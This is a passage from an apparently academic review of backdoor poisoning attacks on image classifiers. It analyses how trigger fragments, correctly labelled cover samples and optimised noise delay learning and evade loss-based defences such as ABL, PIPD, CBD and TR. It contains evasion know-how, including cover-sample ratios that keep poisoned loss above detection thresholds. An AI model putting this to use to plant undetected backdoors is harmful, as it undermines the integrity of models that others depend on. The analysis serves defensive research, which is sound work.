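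{(A(x, βₜ), c) : (x, y) ∈ D, βₜ ∈ Rₜ}, with Rₜ ⊂ R.

A function g then maps each training setting to its full-strength counterpart, and the attacker uses A(x, g(βₜ)) at test time. For Adaptive-Blend, Rₜ contains every choice of eight pieces at 15% opacity, and g maps them all to one setting, sixteen pieces at 20% opacity.

The definition covers many other ways of dividing a trigger. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) tests one in which each poisoned image receives a random 8 × 8 crop, a quarter of the pattern, from a 16 × 16 picture of a dog's face. The aim was to make the trigger resemble the natural features of a class, and was again unrelated to learning speed. Qi and colleagues trace the older idea of training on a weaker trigger to the 2017 paper that introduced Blend, where it was meant to hide the trigger from people looking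 through the dataset.

The definition of "slow release" does not depend on time, although the name suggests that the model receives the trigger bit by bit, and Mo and colleagues describe the backdoor as entering gradually. An attacker who controls only the data fixes the fragments before training starts, and the model sees all of them in the first epoch. Releasing them on a schedule would require control of the training. Any slowing therefore has to come from the signal being weaker and more varied. Mo and colleagues argue that this variety keeps the model from suddenly linking the trigger to the target, which is close to a claim about speed, but their defence tracks how a sample's internal features change from layer to layer and does not use the loss.

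### Triggers that differ from image to image

If an attacker replaces one trigger with m unrelated ones and divides the poisoned images equally among them, the model has to learn m features instead of one, each at 1/m of the original poisoning rate. If every poisoned image has its own unrelated trigger, the images share only their label. The model must then memorise each one separately, as it would any mislabelled image, so their loss should stay high for a long time.

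Such an attack would also fail, because each test image would carry a trigger the model had never seen. For the backdoor to work on new images, the triggers must share a feature, and the model can learn that feature early. How early depends on how simple the feature is for the network, which may not match how varied the triggers look to a person.

Placing the trigger patch at random should slow learning much less in a convolutional network than in a linear classifier. In a linear classifier, a patch that appears in one of m separate positions trains m separate groups of weights, so the gradient towards learning it falls to 1/m of what it would be for a fixed patch. A convolutional network slides the same small filters across the whole image, so a checkerboard trains the same filter in any corner. Many training pipelines already shift and flip images at random, which moves even a patch that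 was inserted at a fixed position.

The Dynamic attack varies the pattern itself, yet Li and colleagues found that its loss was almost zero after two epochs. This is probably because a single generator network draws all the triggers, so they share colours, textures or local shapes that a network detects easily. The attack's success with very few samples supports this explanation. Li and colleagues report that it can work with 50 or 100 poisoned images, and in Qi and colleagues' experiments 150 were enough for an ASR of 97.5%, compared with 89.0% for Blend's single fixed picture. A model could not learn to recognise new triggers from so few examples unless the features it detects were similar across triggers. The attack's original designers also trained the generator together with a classifier, which would favour triggers that a classifier learns easily.

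Dynamic's varied triggers gave it little protection against loss isolation. Chen and colleagues found that, at a 5% poisoning rate, ABL caught 93.00% of Dynamic's poisoned images, compared with 94.76% for BadNets and 87.68% for Blend.

WaNet warps the image slightly and smoothly instead of adding anything. The pixels that change depend on the content of the photograph, so the model has to recognise the distortion rather than fixed pixel values. This seems harder to learn from data alone. Qi and colleagues had to raise the poisoning rate to 2% before WaNet had a substantial ASR. At 5%, Guo and colleagues measured an ASR of 65%, although Chen and colleagues measured 99.10%. ABL still cut the ASR in Chen and colleagues' test to 2.23%, but clean accuracy fell from 93.67% to 84.15%, a much larger loss than ABL caused with BadNets or Dynamic. More clean images may have ended up in the isolated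 set, though Chen and colleagues attribute ABL's accuracy losses in general to too much unlearning.

The best evidence that sample-specific triggers help evade detection comes from *RPP* (2026), a paper on detecting poisoned samples in datasets with unequal class sizes. In its comparison of existing defences, ABL caught 86.4% of BadNets samples, 78.6% of WaNet samples and only 52.8% of samples from ISSBA, which adds a different invisible trigger to each image. ISSBA's triggers are also faint, so their variety alone can't explain the low figure.

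Varying the trigger's strength has its own weakness, because the samples that end up with stronger triggers can be easier to detect. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) applied ideas from Adaptive-Blend to the SIG attack at a 5% poisoning rate. Its defence missed many of the weakly triggered samples but caught most of the strongly triggered ones. It compares the suspect model with CLIP, a separately trained image model, rather than ranking samples by loss. Uneven trigger strength could be worse for the attacker against ABL, which needs only a few hundred quickly learned samples to unlearn the backdoor.

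### Fragments without cover samples

Testing whether trigger fragments slow learning would require leaving out the cover samples and recording the loss. Qi and colleagues left out the cover samples, but tested the resulting attack only against defences that look for clusters. The strongest of these, SPECTRE, detected 96.4% of the poisoned samples in the plain Blend attack. The table shows what each part of Adaptive-Blend contributed.

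| Version of the attack, 150 poisoned samples | ASR before defence | Poisoned samples found by SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Blend | 89.0% | 96.4% |
| Fragments only | 89.0% | 67.3% |
| Cover samples only | 52.1% | 28.0% |
| Fragments and cover samples | 76.5% | 6.9% |

Fragments helped hide the poisoned samples, but removing the ones SPECTRE found and retraining still cut the fragments-only version's ASR to 9.1%. For Adaptive-Patch, using four different patches did almost nothing on its own. Without cover samples, Qi and colleagues found that SPECTRE caught 94.7% of the poisoned images, compared with none in the full attack. These results concern where the images sit in a trained network's representations, and a sample can be well hidden there whether the network learned it early or late.

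In an appendix, Qi and colleagues ran ABL against the full attacks, again with 150 poisoned samples, and reported how much of the isolated 1% was poisoned. The figure was 0% for both adaptive attacks and 0.4%, or 2 images in 500, for plain Blend. Random selection would give 0.3%. With so few poisoned samples, ABL did only about as well as random selection even against the full, unbroken Blend trigger. That left no room for fragmented triggers to improve on it, so the 0% figures don't show that fragmenting helps.

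The same test helps to settle whether ABL failed at a 0.3% poisoning rate in Guo and colleagues' comparison only because they had left out gradient ascent. Qi and colleagues describe ABL as using gradient ascent, yet only 4.2% of the images it isolated for BadNets were poisoned. It isolated 21 of the 150 poisoned images, far more than chance would, along with 479 clean ones. Gradient ascent therefore does not make ABL effective at a 0.3% poisoning rate, even against an ordinary patch.

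Fragments could make a visible difference at higher poisoning rates, where ABL normally works. By the linear estimate, Adaptive-Blend's fragments at a 5% poisoning rate should be about as hard to learn as the full trigger at 0.7%. ABL reduced Blend's ASR to 8.58% at a 1% rate, so the estimate puts fragments at 5% near the limit of where ABL works, and theory alone isn't enough to predict whether ABL would stop them.

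### The dispute over PIPD

Chen and colleagues tested their defence, PIPD, against one of the adaptive attacks with 5% of the training data poisoned. The attack success rate (ASR) fell from 96.46% without a defence to 1.19% with PIPD, 4.77% with ABL and 5.37% with ASD. The attack did not appear to threaten defences based on early learning.

Guo and colleagues got the opposite result with a version of Adaptive-Blend that included cover samples. PIPD and ABL caught none of the poisoned images at a poisoning rate of 5% or 0.3%. ASD marked 39% and 33% of them as suspect, but it also marked about half of all clean images, so it did worse than a random split. After 10 epochs, the loss AUC was below 0.5 at both rates, which means the model was learning the clean images first. Guo and colleagues say in a footnote that PIPD works against Adaptive-Blend only if the dataset contains no cover samples.

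Chen and colleagues do not make clear which attack they ran. They call it "A-Patch" in their results table, but "Adaptive-Blend (A-Patch)" and "A-Blend" in their appendix. The appendix gives a poisoning rate of 5% but no figure for cover samples. The attack success rate without a defence was 96.46%, well above the 82% that Guo and colleagues measured for Adaptive-Blend with cover samples at the same poisoning rate. Leaving out the cover samples would explain the difference, but so would using Adaptive-Patch, which had the higher success rate in Qi and colleagues' tests.

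Chen and colleagues also report that PIPD caught at least 99.68% of this attack's poisoned samples, but that figure is weak evidence about learning speed because they assembled the starting 1% by hand, with between 20% and 80% clean images. PIPD therefore always began with at least 100 poisoned images. Guo and colleagues instead started PIPD from the samples that ABL had isolated, which included essentially no poisoned ones in their tests on Adaptive-Blend. PIPD never revises this starting set, so it could not recover.

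If Guo and colleagues' footnote is right, fragments alone do not slow learning enough to defeat PIPD at a 5% poisoning rate. This seems to be the closest the literature comes to separating the effect of fragments from that of cover samples, but the evidence is thin because the footnote gives no detection rates or loss values for the run without cover samples. Tests of the complete attacks do not all agree either. In *RPP*, ABL caught 50.2% of Adaptive-Blend samples and 55.8% of Adaptive-Patch samples, compared with 90.2% for plain Blend, whereas Guo and colleagues found that it caught none of the adaptive samples. No published experiment appears to report loss curves, loss AUC or isolation precision for a fragmented trigger without cover samples, so the effect of fragmentation alone on learning speed remains unmeasured.

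Guo and colleagues provide more direct evidence that cover samples can slow learning without trigger fragments. They added cover samples to an attack with an ordinary, complete patch at a 5% poisoning rate, and trained the model with one part of their own defence, which uses only images whose labels match the model's predictions. During the first 10 epochs, the loss on the poisoned images stayed well above the loss on the clean ones. Without the cover samples, the same procedure produced a backdoored model.

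## Triggered samples with correct labels

A cover sample carries the trigger but keeps its correct label. Suppose an attacker stamps a checkerboard on a photograph of a cat and labels it "airplane". The model can lower its loss on that image by treating the checkerboard as a sign of "airplane". If the attacker also stamps the checkerboard on a second cat photograph but leaves the label as "cat", that rule fails on the second image. To fit both images, the model has to find some other difference between them, which should take longer than learning a trigger that always comes with the same label.

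A data-only attacker can add cover samples, since this changes only the training images. Cover samples require a larger poison budget and usually lower the attack success rate.

### Where cover samples came from

The first attackers to use cover samples wanted to hide poison from defences that examine a model's internal features. In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) found that backdoored traffic-sign classifiers handled the trigger separately from the rest of the image. When they put the trigger on random images that belonged to no class, the models assigned at least 98.7% of them to the target class. This separate handling also made poisoned images easy to tell apart from clean ones in the internal features.

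The targeted contamination attack (TaCT) poisons images from a single source class and adds cover samples, which are triggered images from other classes with their correct labels. The model then has to learn that the trigger matters only in combination with the source class. With about 800 poisoned images (2% of the training set) and only 40 cover images (0.1%), the model assigned 97.0% of triggered source-class images to the target class, but only 12.1% of triggered images from other classes. In similar attacks without cover samples, it assigned around 60% of triggered images from other classes to the target.

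Nguyen and Tran used a related idea in Dynamic (2020) and WaNet (2021), in which the attacker originally controlled the training. Dynamic sometimes puts the trigger made for one image on a different image and keeps the correct label, so that each trigger works only on its own image. WaNet has a "noise mode" that warps some images at random and keeps their labels, so that the model responds only to the attacker's particular warp. These images carry patterns close to the trigger, so they are not cover samples in the strict sense. They force the model to learn a more exact trigger without contradicting the link between that trigger and the target.

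Qi and colleagues dropped TaCT's restriction to one source class. In Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch, they add the trigger to images from all classes and randomly choose which ones get the target label. They call the correctly labelled ones "regularization samples", and Mo and colleagues call the technique "laundry". The purpose was still to blur internal features, and the effect grew with the number of cover samples. SPECTRE found 67.3% of Adaptive-Blend's 150 poisoned samples with no cover samples, 37.1% with 100, and none with 200.

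In their 2025 comparison of defences, Guo and colleagues later reported that cover samples also delay the learning of poisoned ones, and presented this as a new finding. They attribute the delay to conflicting signals about the trigger from the two kinds of sample.

### A floor under the loss

A simple calculation shows how large the delay could be. It is an illustration and does not come from any of these studies. Suppose the training set has P poisoned samples and C cover samples, none of the cover samples belongs to the target class, and the model responds only to the trigger. It then gives "airplane" the same probability q on every triggered image. The poisoned samples contribute −P · ln q to the total loss. The cover samples need the remaining probability, 1 − q, so the part of their loss that depends on q is −C · ln(1 − q). The sum is smallest when q = P/(P + C), which is simply the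 share of triggered images labelled "airplane". The loss on each poisoned sample is then

ln(1 + C/P).

The model could lower this loss by raising q, but the loss on the cover samples would rise by more, so training settles at this value. Without cover samples, this loss could fall to zero.

| Cover samples per 100 poisoned | Probability of the target label | Floor on the poisoned loss | Attack with this ratio |
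|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 0.05 | TaCT, fewest cover samples |
| 50 | 67% | 0.41 | TaCT, most cover samples |
| 65 | 61% | 0.50 | None (ABL's threshold) |
| 100 | 50% | 0.69 | Adaptive-Blend |
| 200 | 33% | 1.10 | Adaptive-Patch |

ABL uses gradient ascent to keep the loss on ordinary images near 0.5 and relies on the loss on poisoned samples falling far below that. With equal numbers of poisoned and cover samples, a model that responds only to the trigger would have a loss of 0.69 on the poisoned ones, slightly higher than on clean images. With half as many cover samples, that loss would fall no lower than 0.41, just under the 0.5 threshold. Because gradient ascent raises any loss below 0.5, those poisoned samples might well remain hard to tell apart from clean ones too. An attacker may therefore not need the full 65 cover samples per 100.

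The calculation also suggests when the slowing happens. In the linear picture used earlier for faint triggers, each training step moves the trigger's "airplane" weights in proportion to

P · (1 − p) − C · p,

where p is the probability that the model currently gives "airplane" on triggered images. An untrained ten-class model starts at p = 0.1. With C = P, the push is then 0.8P, compared with 0.9P without cover samples, so the first steps are hardly slower. At p = 0.4 the push is 0.2P instead of 0.6P, and at p = 0.5 it is zero. Cover samples should let the poisoned loss fall quickly at first and then hold it on a plateau while the loss on clean images goes on falling past it.

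The backdoor could already work during that plateau. A model that responds only to the trigger would assign a probability of 50% to "airplane" and about 6% to each of the other nine classes. It would therefore classify every triggered image as an airplane, even though the loss on the poisoned samples was 0.69.

The floor depends only on the ratio C/P, so if the calculation is roughly right, adding cover samples in a fixed proportion to poisoned samples should slow the learning of poisoned samples at high poisoning rates as well as low ones. A faint trigger, by contrast, becomes easier to learn as the attacker adds more poisoned samples.

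### When the image resolves the conflict

A real network also uses the rest of the image, and whether this removes the floor depends on how the attacker chose the cover samples.

In Adaptive-Blend, recognising the picture doesn't help the network predict a triggered cat's label, because Qi and colleagues chose at random which triggered cats to label "airplane", and about half have each label. The best general rule gives each label a 50% probability, so the poisoned loss stays at 0.69. To go lower, the network has to memorise accidental details of individual images, as it would for ordinary labelling mistakes, and networks usually do this late in training.

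An even split also leaves the model about equally likely to give a new triggered image the target label or the correct one. When Qi and colleagues used the same full trigger in training and testing, the ASR was 52.1%, close to an even split, though this is only one attack and the match may be coincidence. Such a balance would help explain the use of a stronger trigger in testing, which could shift predictions towards the target.

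TaCT is different because the label of a triggered image depends on the image's class. Triggered images get the target label if they come from the source class and keep their correct label if they come from a cover class. Once the network recognises the source class, it can fit both groups and the floor disappears. TaCT should therefore delay learning of the poison roughly until the network has learned that class. Tang and colleagues' result with 40 cover images suggests that networks need little help to learn a rule that combines trigger and class.

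In a clean-label attack, the poisoned images really do show airplanes and the cover samples really do show cats, so the labels don't conflict and a network can fit them all while ignoring the trigger. In an appendix, Guo and colleagues tried this combination with the frequency trigger. Adding cover samples reduced the ASR from 99% to 2% at a 5% poisoning rate, and from 69% to 2% at 0.3%. They say that clean-label attacks are inefficient anyway, because a model tends to learn the true features of the class in preference to the trigger. Cover samples remove the remaining benefit of learning the trigger, so loss isolation can't detect the attack, but only because the attack no longer works. Of the attacks discussed so far, cover samples could help most with those that relabel images at random.

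### Learning order under Adaptive-Blend

Guo and colleagues' results for Adaptive-Blend, mentioned earlier with PIPD, fit the calculation. At both poisoning rates, the loss AUC after 10 epochs was below 0.5 and ABL's detection rate was 0.00.

The result at 5% is more informative than the one at 0.3%, because ABL caught 95% of the samples with a plain patch at 5% but failed against the same patch at 0.3%. Against Adaptive-Blend at 5%, ABL isolated 2,500 images. A random choice of that size would have included about 125 of the 2,500 poisoned samples, but the share ABL caught rounds to 0.00, which means 12 at most. The poisoned samples were thus almost absent from the low-loss end of the ranking, a stronger effect than mixing them evenly with the clean ones.

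PIPD and ASD failed too, and so did Victim and Beneficiary (VaB), a defence that looks for poisoned samples after only three epochs of training. At a 5% poisoning rate, VaB detected every patched image but only 5% of the Adaptive-Blend samples, while flagging 25% of the clean samples.

By this calculation, the poisoned samples could still be ahead for a short period early in training, before the delay sets in, and an AUC measured at epoch 10 would not show it. VaB's failure suggests that any such lead in these runs had gone by the third epoch.

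Guo and colleagues judged CBD by the finished model because the method does not pick out samples. At a 5% poisoning rate, CBD brought the ASR of the patch and frequency attacks below 10%, but it failed against Adaptive-Blend. CBD's weighting formula shows why. Suppose a poisoned sample has a loss of 2.3 under the second model, whose predictions are still at chance level. If the first model has learned the trigger and its loss is 0.01, the sample's weight in the second model's training is 0.01/2.31, or about 0.004. If cover samples have held the first model's loss at 0.69, the weight is 0.69/2.99, or about 0.23, which is more than 50 times as large.

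The effect on learning order also seems to last at poisoning rates where the original benefit, blurred features, does not. One component of Guo and colleagues' defence flags samples whose internal features lie far from those of known clean images. It caught 7% of the Adaptive-Blend samples at a 0.3% poisoning rate and 99% at 5%, while ABL caught none at either rate. Qi and colleagues had also found that their attacks became much easier to detect from features when they used 1,000 poisoned samples. These results would be expected if the delay depends on the ratio of cover samples to poisoned ones, while the blurring depends on there being few poisoned samples in total.

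### Separating cover samples from fragments

Adaptive-Blend also trains on faint fragments of its trigger, so these results don't prove that the cover samples caused the delay. Guo and colleagues' test of an ordinary patch with cover samples is more direct, but they trained with a part of their defence that would make even a small initial delay grow. It starts from a network warmed up on 100 trusted images and trains only on images whose labels match the network's predictions. As long as the network recognises cats, this filter removes a poisoned cat image labelled "airplane", so its loss stays high. The filter keeps triggered cat images labelled "cat", which are the cover samples that oppose the backdoor.

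The comparison still supports a causal role for cover samples, since the same procedure produced a backdoored model without them and a clean one with them. But it provides little evidence about the size of the delay in ordinary training. A better test would train normally on a plain patch at 5%, vary the number of cover samples from none to twice the number of poisoned ones, and record the loss AUC and ABL's isolation precision each time. The calculation predicts that precision will fall steadily as the ratio rises towards 65 per 100. No such test appears to have been published.

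### Results from other studies

*Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2026) provides independent evidence that ABL and CBD fail against Adaptive-Blend. ABL reduced the ASR of the plain Blend attack to 0% but left Adaptive-Blend at about 76%. CBD left Blend at about 17% and Adaptive-Blend at about 88%. These figures are for the finished models, so they don't show the order in which the models learned the samples.

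Zhao and Wressnegger's own defence also relies on models becoming certain about poisoned samples early. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over several classes, and adds up each sample's entropy over many epochs. In each epoch it also retrains the model on the most uncertain samples with softened labels, which keeps the model unsure about them. It then trains a new model only on samples with a high total. They report that this stopped every attack they tried, though entropy totals alone were not enough against the more complex attacks, among which they include Qi and colleagues'. The defence's success suggests that cover samples leave some trace of the poison during training, even when a ranking by loss at one moment misses it.

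It is less clear how Zhao and Wressnegger's earlier defence, HARVEY, would perform, because the six attacks in its main evaluation did not include TaCT or either of Qi and colleagues' attacks. HARVEY picks its initial lower-loss half after 20 epochs. If Adaptive-Blend still had a loss AUC below 0.5 at that point, that half would probably contain less of the poison than the other, and HARVEY would begin by strengthening the wrong samples.

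In *LFPD*, an earlier study from the Cagliari group, Guo, Demontis and colleagues (2024) tested all three attacks that use cover samples. They poisoned 0.3% of CIFAR-10, added another 0.3% as cover samples, and trained a different network on enlarged images. They set each defence's cut-off at the point that best separated the poisoned samples from the clean ones, which a real defender could not do. Even so, PIPD caught all the Adaptive-Blend samples but also flagged 99.2% of the clean ones. For Adaptive-Patch, it caught 85.3% of the poisoned samples and flagged 81.6% of the clean ones. It did somewhat better against TaCT, catching 90% of the poisoned samples and flagging 59.1% of the clean ones.

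The order of these results is consistent with TaCT's conflict being easier to resolve. But PIPD also failed against a plain patch at a 0.3% poisoning rate in the 2025 comparison, so the low rate could explain most of the failure even without cover samples.

Confusion training gave the clearest contrary result. This defence is designed to widen the gap between learning the backdoor and learning ordinary classes. It mixes in clean images with random labels, which disrupt the learning of ordinary classes but leave the backdoor intact. In the same 2024 tests, it caught every TaCT sample and flagged no clean ones, despite the cover samples. Guo and colleagues attribute this to TaCT's visible trigger. Against Adaptive-Blend, it caught 78.6% but flagged 58.9% of clean samples.

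In the later comparison, the outcome depends on how much trusted data the defender has. With 100 clean images, confusion training caught 91% of Adaptive-Blend samples at a 5% poisoning rate, but it also flagged 62% of clean samples. With 2,000 clean images, Guo and colleagues report that it found almost all the poisoned samples in all three of their attacks, with hardly any false alarms. A defender with enough trusted data can therefore detect a difference between poisoned and clean samples that ABL cannot find.

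In *RPP*, ABL caught about half of the poisoned samples for both Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch, which is harder to reconcile with a detection rate of zero. A smaller proportion of cover samples or a different ABL setting would produce such a result. If ABL really isolated half the poison, it would usually have enough to unlearn the backdoor, but Zhao and Wressnegger found that the backdoor largely survived. On balance, the evidence suggests that cover samples in a one-to-one ratio defeat ABL, but the size of the effect varies too much between studies to give a single figure.

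### Conflicting labels without cover samples

An attacker can create a similar conflict by giving the trigger several targets. In an all-to-X attack, the trigger leads to one of X target classes, depending on the image's original class. A model that responds only to the trigger cannot distinguish between these cases. If the targets are equally common, its lowest possible average loss is ln X, which it reaches by giving each target a probability of 1/X. This minimum is 0.69 for two targets, the same as with one cover sample per poisoned sample, and 2.3 for ten targets, the same as uniform guessing on a ten-class dataset.

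*Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) plots the loss for different values of X. The loss on poisoned samples fell rapidly only when X was 1. As X increased, the gap shrank, and at X = 10 the poisoned samples had a higher loss than the clean ones. Since these attacks don't need cover samples, the result suggests that the slower learning comes from disagreement among the labels of triggered images.

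Each class has its own fixed target, so the conflict lasts only until the model can recognise the original classes, as with TaCT. The trigger also can no longer send every image to the same class, as it can in Adaptive-Blend.

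## Optimising poisoned samples to keep their loss high

Cover samples slow the learning of a trigger by giving some triggered images a conflicting label. A data-only attacker can instead alter the pixels of the poisoned samples. The attacker trains a surrogate model, looks for small changes to each poisoned image that make the surrogate worse at predicting the target label, and releases the altered images. If the images are equally hard for the victim's model to learn, their loss will stay high during the early epochs and loss isolation will miss them.

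In 2021, Li and colleagues could not see how an attacker could keep the loss of poisoned samples high without controlling the training. Two years later, Zhang and colleagues built such an attack to test their own defence, CBD. Two other teams tested variants of the attack on their own defences, ASD and the newer Trapping and Removing. All three defences withstood the attacks, and the teams gave much the same explanation, that noise optimised on a surrogate model loses its effect on a freshly trained one. This is plausible, but none of the teams tested it directly.

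### The min-max objective

Zhang and colleagues assume a data-only attacker who has the whole clean dataset and may know the victim's network. The attacker first poisons some images in the usual way, for example with the BadNets checkerboard, and then adds noise δᵢ to each poisoned image xᵢ. With f as the surrogate, θ as its parameters and L as the cross-entropy loss, the objective is

min over θ of [ Σ L(f(x; θ), y) + Σ max over δᵢ of L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ) ], with every δᵢ no larger than ε.

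The first sum runs over the clean samples and the second over the poisoned ones, whose label yᵢ is the attacker's target. The inner maximisation finds the noise that makes the target label hardest to predict, and the outer minimisation trains the surrogate to predict that label despite the noise. Without the outer minimisation, the attacker would fit the noise to a model that had never learned the trigger, and would not know whether the backdoor could still form with the noise added.

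Each round of the loop has three parts. In the model step, the surrogate trains as usual on the clean images and the current versions of the poisoned ones. In the noise step, the attacker holds the surrogate's parameters fixed, calculates how each pixel affects the loss on each poisoned image, and shifts the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the loss, repeating this a few times. Clipping then moves any pixel value that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit, so that people won't notice the noise. In the next round, the surrogate trains on these harder images.

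Researchers use the same noise step to make adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a trained model misclassifies them. In *Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense via Bridging Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues applied it to poisoned images from six attacks on CIFAR-10, using models that already had the backdoor. For every attack, the models assigned at least 40% of the altered images to their true class. The noise therefore often seems to cancel the trigger's effect, so that a model classifies a triggered cat labelled "airplane" as a cat.

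Zhang and colleagues limited the noise to 8 brightness levels out of 255. Noise this small can still compete with a solid patch because it can use the whole image. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), and a 3 × 3 patch covers 27 of them. In a linear classifier whose weights are all the same size, changing those 27 numbers by their full range moves the score by 27 units, while changing all 3,072 by 8/255 in the worst direction moves it by 96. The patch has more influence once the model has learned the trigger. If the weights on the patch are ten times the others, the patch moves the score by 270 units and the noise moves it by only about 104.

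Deep networks show a similar resistance once they have learned a backdoor. Yin and colleagues needed more noise steps to change the prediction on poisoned images than on clean ones, for all six attacks. In *Mellivora Capensis*, Pu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that the predictions on most BadNets and Blend samples also changed little when they perturbed part of the image. The noise is therefore most likely to work before the surrogate has learned the trigger firmly, which is a reason to train the surrogate and fit the noise at the same time.

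### The tests on CBD and ASD

CBD relies on its first model learning the backdoor within about five epochs, so that its second model can avoid it. Zhang and colleagues attacked CBD with poisoned CIFAR-10 images, using a 16-layer network as the surrogate. They ran the loop for 10 epochs with five noise steps in each round, and tried four triggers, including Trojan, a patch designed to activate chosen neurons strongly.

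| Trigger | ASR with noise, no defence | ASR without noise, CBD | ASR with noise, CBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.62% | 1.06% | 4.31% |
| Trojan | 99.85% | 1.24% | 3.77% |
| Blend | 97.63% | 1.96% | 2.57% |
| WaNet | 97.24% | 4.24% | 5.19% |

The noise made the attack slightly more successful against CBD with all four triggers, but the ASR never rose much above 5%. CBD's clean accuracy also fell, from 87.46% to 84.19% with the BadNets trigger. Zhang and colleagues don't report how much the results varied between training runs, so these may be small real effects or just chance variation.

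They also plotted the loss on the surrogate while the loop ran. The loss on the poisoned samples normally falls almost to zero within several epochs, but the noise kept it higher. They did not plot the loss for a new model trained on the finished images, the curve that matters to a defender. The explanation they call most probable is that the noise becomes less effective when training restarts from random parameters.

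Other groups' results suggest that CBD was not an especially difficult target. On an 18-layer network, Yin and colleagues found that it left Blend with an ASR of 64.53% and SIG with 83.31%, and Zhu and colleagues measured 79.71% for WaNet. None of these attacks used optimised noise. Zhang and colleagues suggest that WaNet does comparatively well against CBD because the first model has more trouble learning its trigger. If so, delaying the first model substantially should have added more than the few points in the table, so the noise probably delayed it very little. A test on the 18-layer network would have been more demanding.

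Gao and colleagues took a different approach to attacking ASD, a defence that looks for samples whose loss drops sharply in one epoch of training. They trained a clean surrogate model in advance and used it to optimise a single trigger covering the whole image, which could change each pixel by up to 32 brightness levels instead of 8. They aimed for small gradients on poisoned samples, so that each training step would reduce the loss on those samples only slightly, and large gradients on clean ones. The attack had an ASR of 99.8% without a defence and 1.4% with ASD. They also attribute the low ASR with ASD to poor transfer from the surrogate.

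This attack optimises for a small drop in loss rather than a high loss. The gradient of cross-entropy is smallest when a model already gives the label a probability near 100%, so the optimisation could have found a pattern that the clean model classified as an airplane. A new model might learn such a pattern early, along with the other features of airplanes, and the attack could then fail even if the pattern transferred perfectly.

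### Trapping and Removing

Zhu and colleagues based their defence, Trapping and Removing (TR), on an experiment in which a side branch learned triggers sooner than the main network. TR adds a small side branch, encourages it to learn the backdoor, and deletes it after training.

During training, TR combines the predictions of the two branches. The weight on each depends on the entropy of its prediction:

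main network's weight = E(main) / (E(main) + E(side)).

If the side branch's prediction for an image is nearly certain (entropy 0.1) and the main network's is uncertain (entropy 1.9), the main network gets 95% of the weight. It can then learn easy clean images that the side branch learned first. This weighting would also let the main network learn the poisoned images, so from the second epoch TR penalises the two branches for having similar features or predictions. Two further terms use the average features of each class from the previous epoch to keep the side branch's features consistent with what it learned earlier and to push each branch away from what the other has learned.

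On poisoned images, the main network eventually assigns high confidence to a class other than the target, and the side branch supplies the target label. On an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, TR reduced the average ASR of ten attacks from 94.54% to 0.44%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.50% to 93.44%.

### Three attacks on TR

Zhu and colleagues tested three adaptive attacks on TR in 2026. All three use the min-max loop on CIFAR-10 for 10 epochs, with the same noise limit as the attack on CBD, and assume that the attacker knows the victim's network. They differ in what the noise step is designed to increase.

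The first attack increases the entropy of the surrogate's prediction, so that the side branch will be slow to become certain about poisoned samples. High entropy and high loss are related but not the same. If a model gives a poisoned image a 99% probability of "cat" and 1% of "airplane", its loss on the label "airplane" is 4.6, but its entropy is only 0.06. Entropy is highest when all ten classes have a probability of 10%, which gives a loss of 2.3. This attack had an ASR of 99.99% before the defence and 0% after it.

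The second uses noise that raises the loss of the surrogate's own side branch on the target label. This worked on the surrogate, where the main branch had an ASR of 99.84% and the side branch only 55.59%. When Zhu and colleagues trained a model with TR on the same images, its side branch still learned the poisoned samples first, and the final ASR was 0.01%.

The third attack adds noise that makes the network's features for a poisoned image more similar to those for the original, as measured by cosine similarity. This affects the separation between poisoned and clean samples more than their loss. The attack was weaker than the other two even before TR was applied, with an ASR of 80.84% on a 16-layer network, which TR reduced to 1.90%. According to Zhu and colleagues, it left more of the backdoor in the main network than the other two did.

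### Which model the undefended figures describe

Comparing clean accuracy raises a question about the tests on TR. Each cell in the last two columns gives clean accuracy followed by ASR.

| Defence and aim of the noise | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| CBD: high loss (BadNets trigger) | 84.55%, 99.62% | 84.19%, 4.31% |
| ASD: small drop in loss | 94.8%, 99.8% | 93.6%, 1.4% |
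| TR: high entropy | 88.23%, 99.99% | 94.49%, 0% |
| TR: high loss in the side branch | 81.04%, 99.84% | 94.16%, 0.01% |
| TR: features like those of clean images | 75.58%, 80.84% | 90.03%, 1.90% |

TR appears to raise clean accuracy by between 6 and 14 points in all three tests, although it usually lowers it slightly. Elsewhere in the same paper, undefended models under the BadNets attack reach 94.36% with the 18-layer network and 90.46% with the 16-layer one. The low figures in the table probably describe the surrogates after their 10 epochs, rather than undefended models that Zhu and colleagues trained in full on the finished images.

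If that is right, the drop from 99.99% to 0% reflects both a new model and a defence. A backdoor that disappeared whenever anyone retrained the model would give the same result without a defence. It is also unclear what a new model was supposed to learn in the first attack, because Zhu and colleagues call the noise itself the trigger and don't name an underlying pattern such as a checkerboard.

The tests on CBD and ASD are easier to interpret. Their undefended models are about as accurate as the same networks under ordinary attacks, which suggests that both teams trained a new model in full. The backdoor evidently survived retraining in those tests, but it is unclear whether the slower learning of the poisoned samples did too.

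### Why the delay might not transfer

Noise that worked on a surrogate might fail on a new model for at least three reasons, which have different implications.

One is that the new model has different weights. In the linear example, the noise contributed 96 units because it matched the sign of every weight in the surrogate. If only 60% of the signs were the same in the victim's model, it would contribute about 19 units, less than the patch's 27. If the signs agreed only by chance, it would typically contribute less than 2. Adversarial noise made for one trained network often works on others, so the agreement is usually better than chance, but it may still be too weak to hide the trigger.

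Another possibility is that the noise is optimised for too late a stage of training. The finished noise suits a surrogate that has already trained for 10 epochs, but CBD's first model learns the backdoor within about five, and TR trains for only one epoch before it starts to separate the branches. At that stage the victim's model has barely begun to recognise cats, so noise that strengthens cat features may have little effect.

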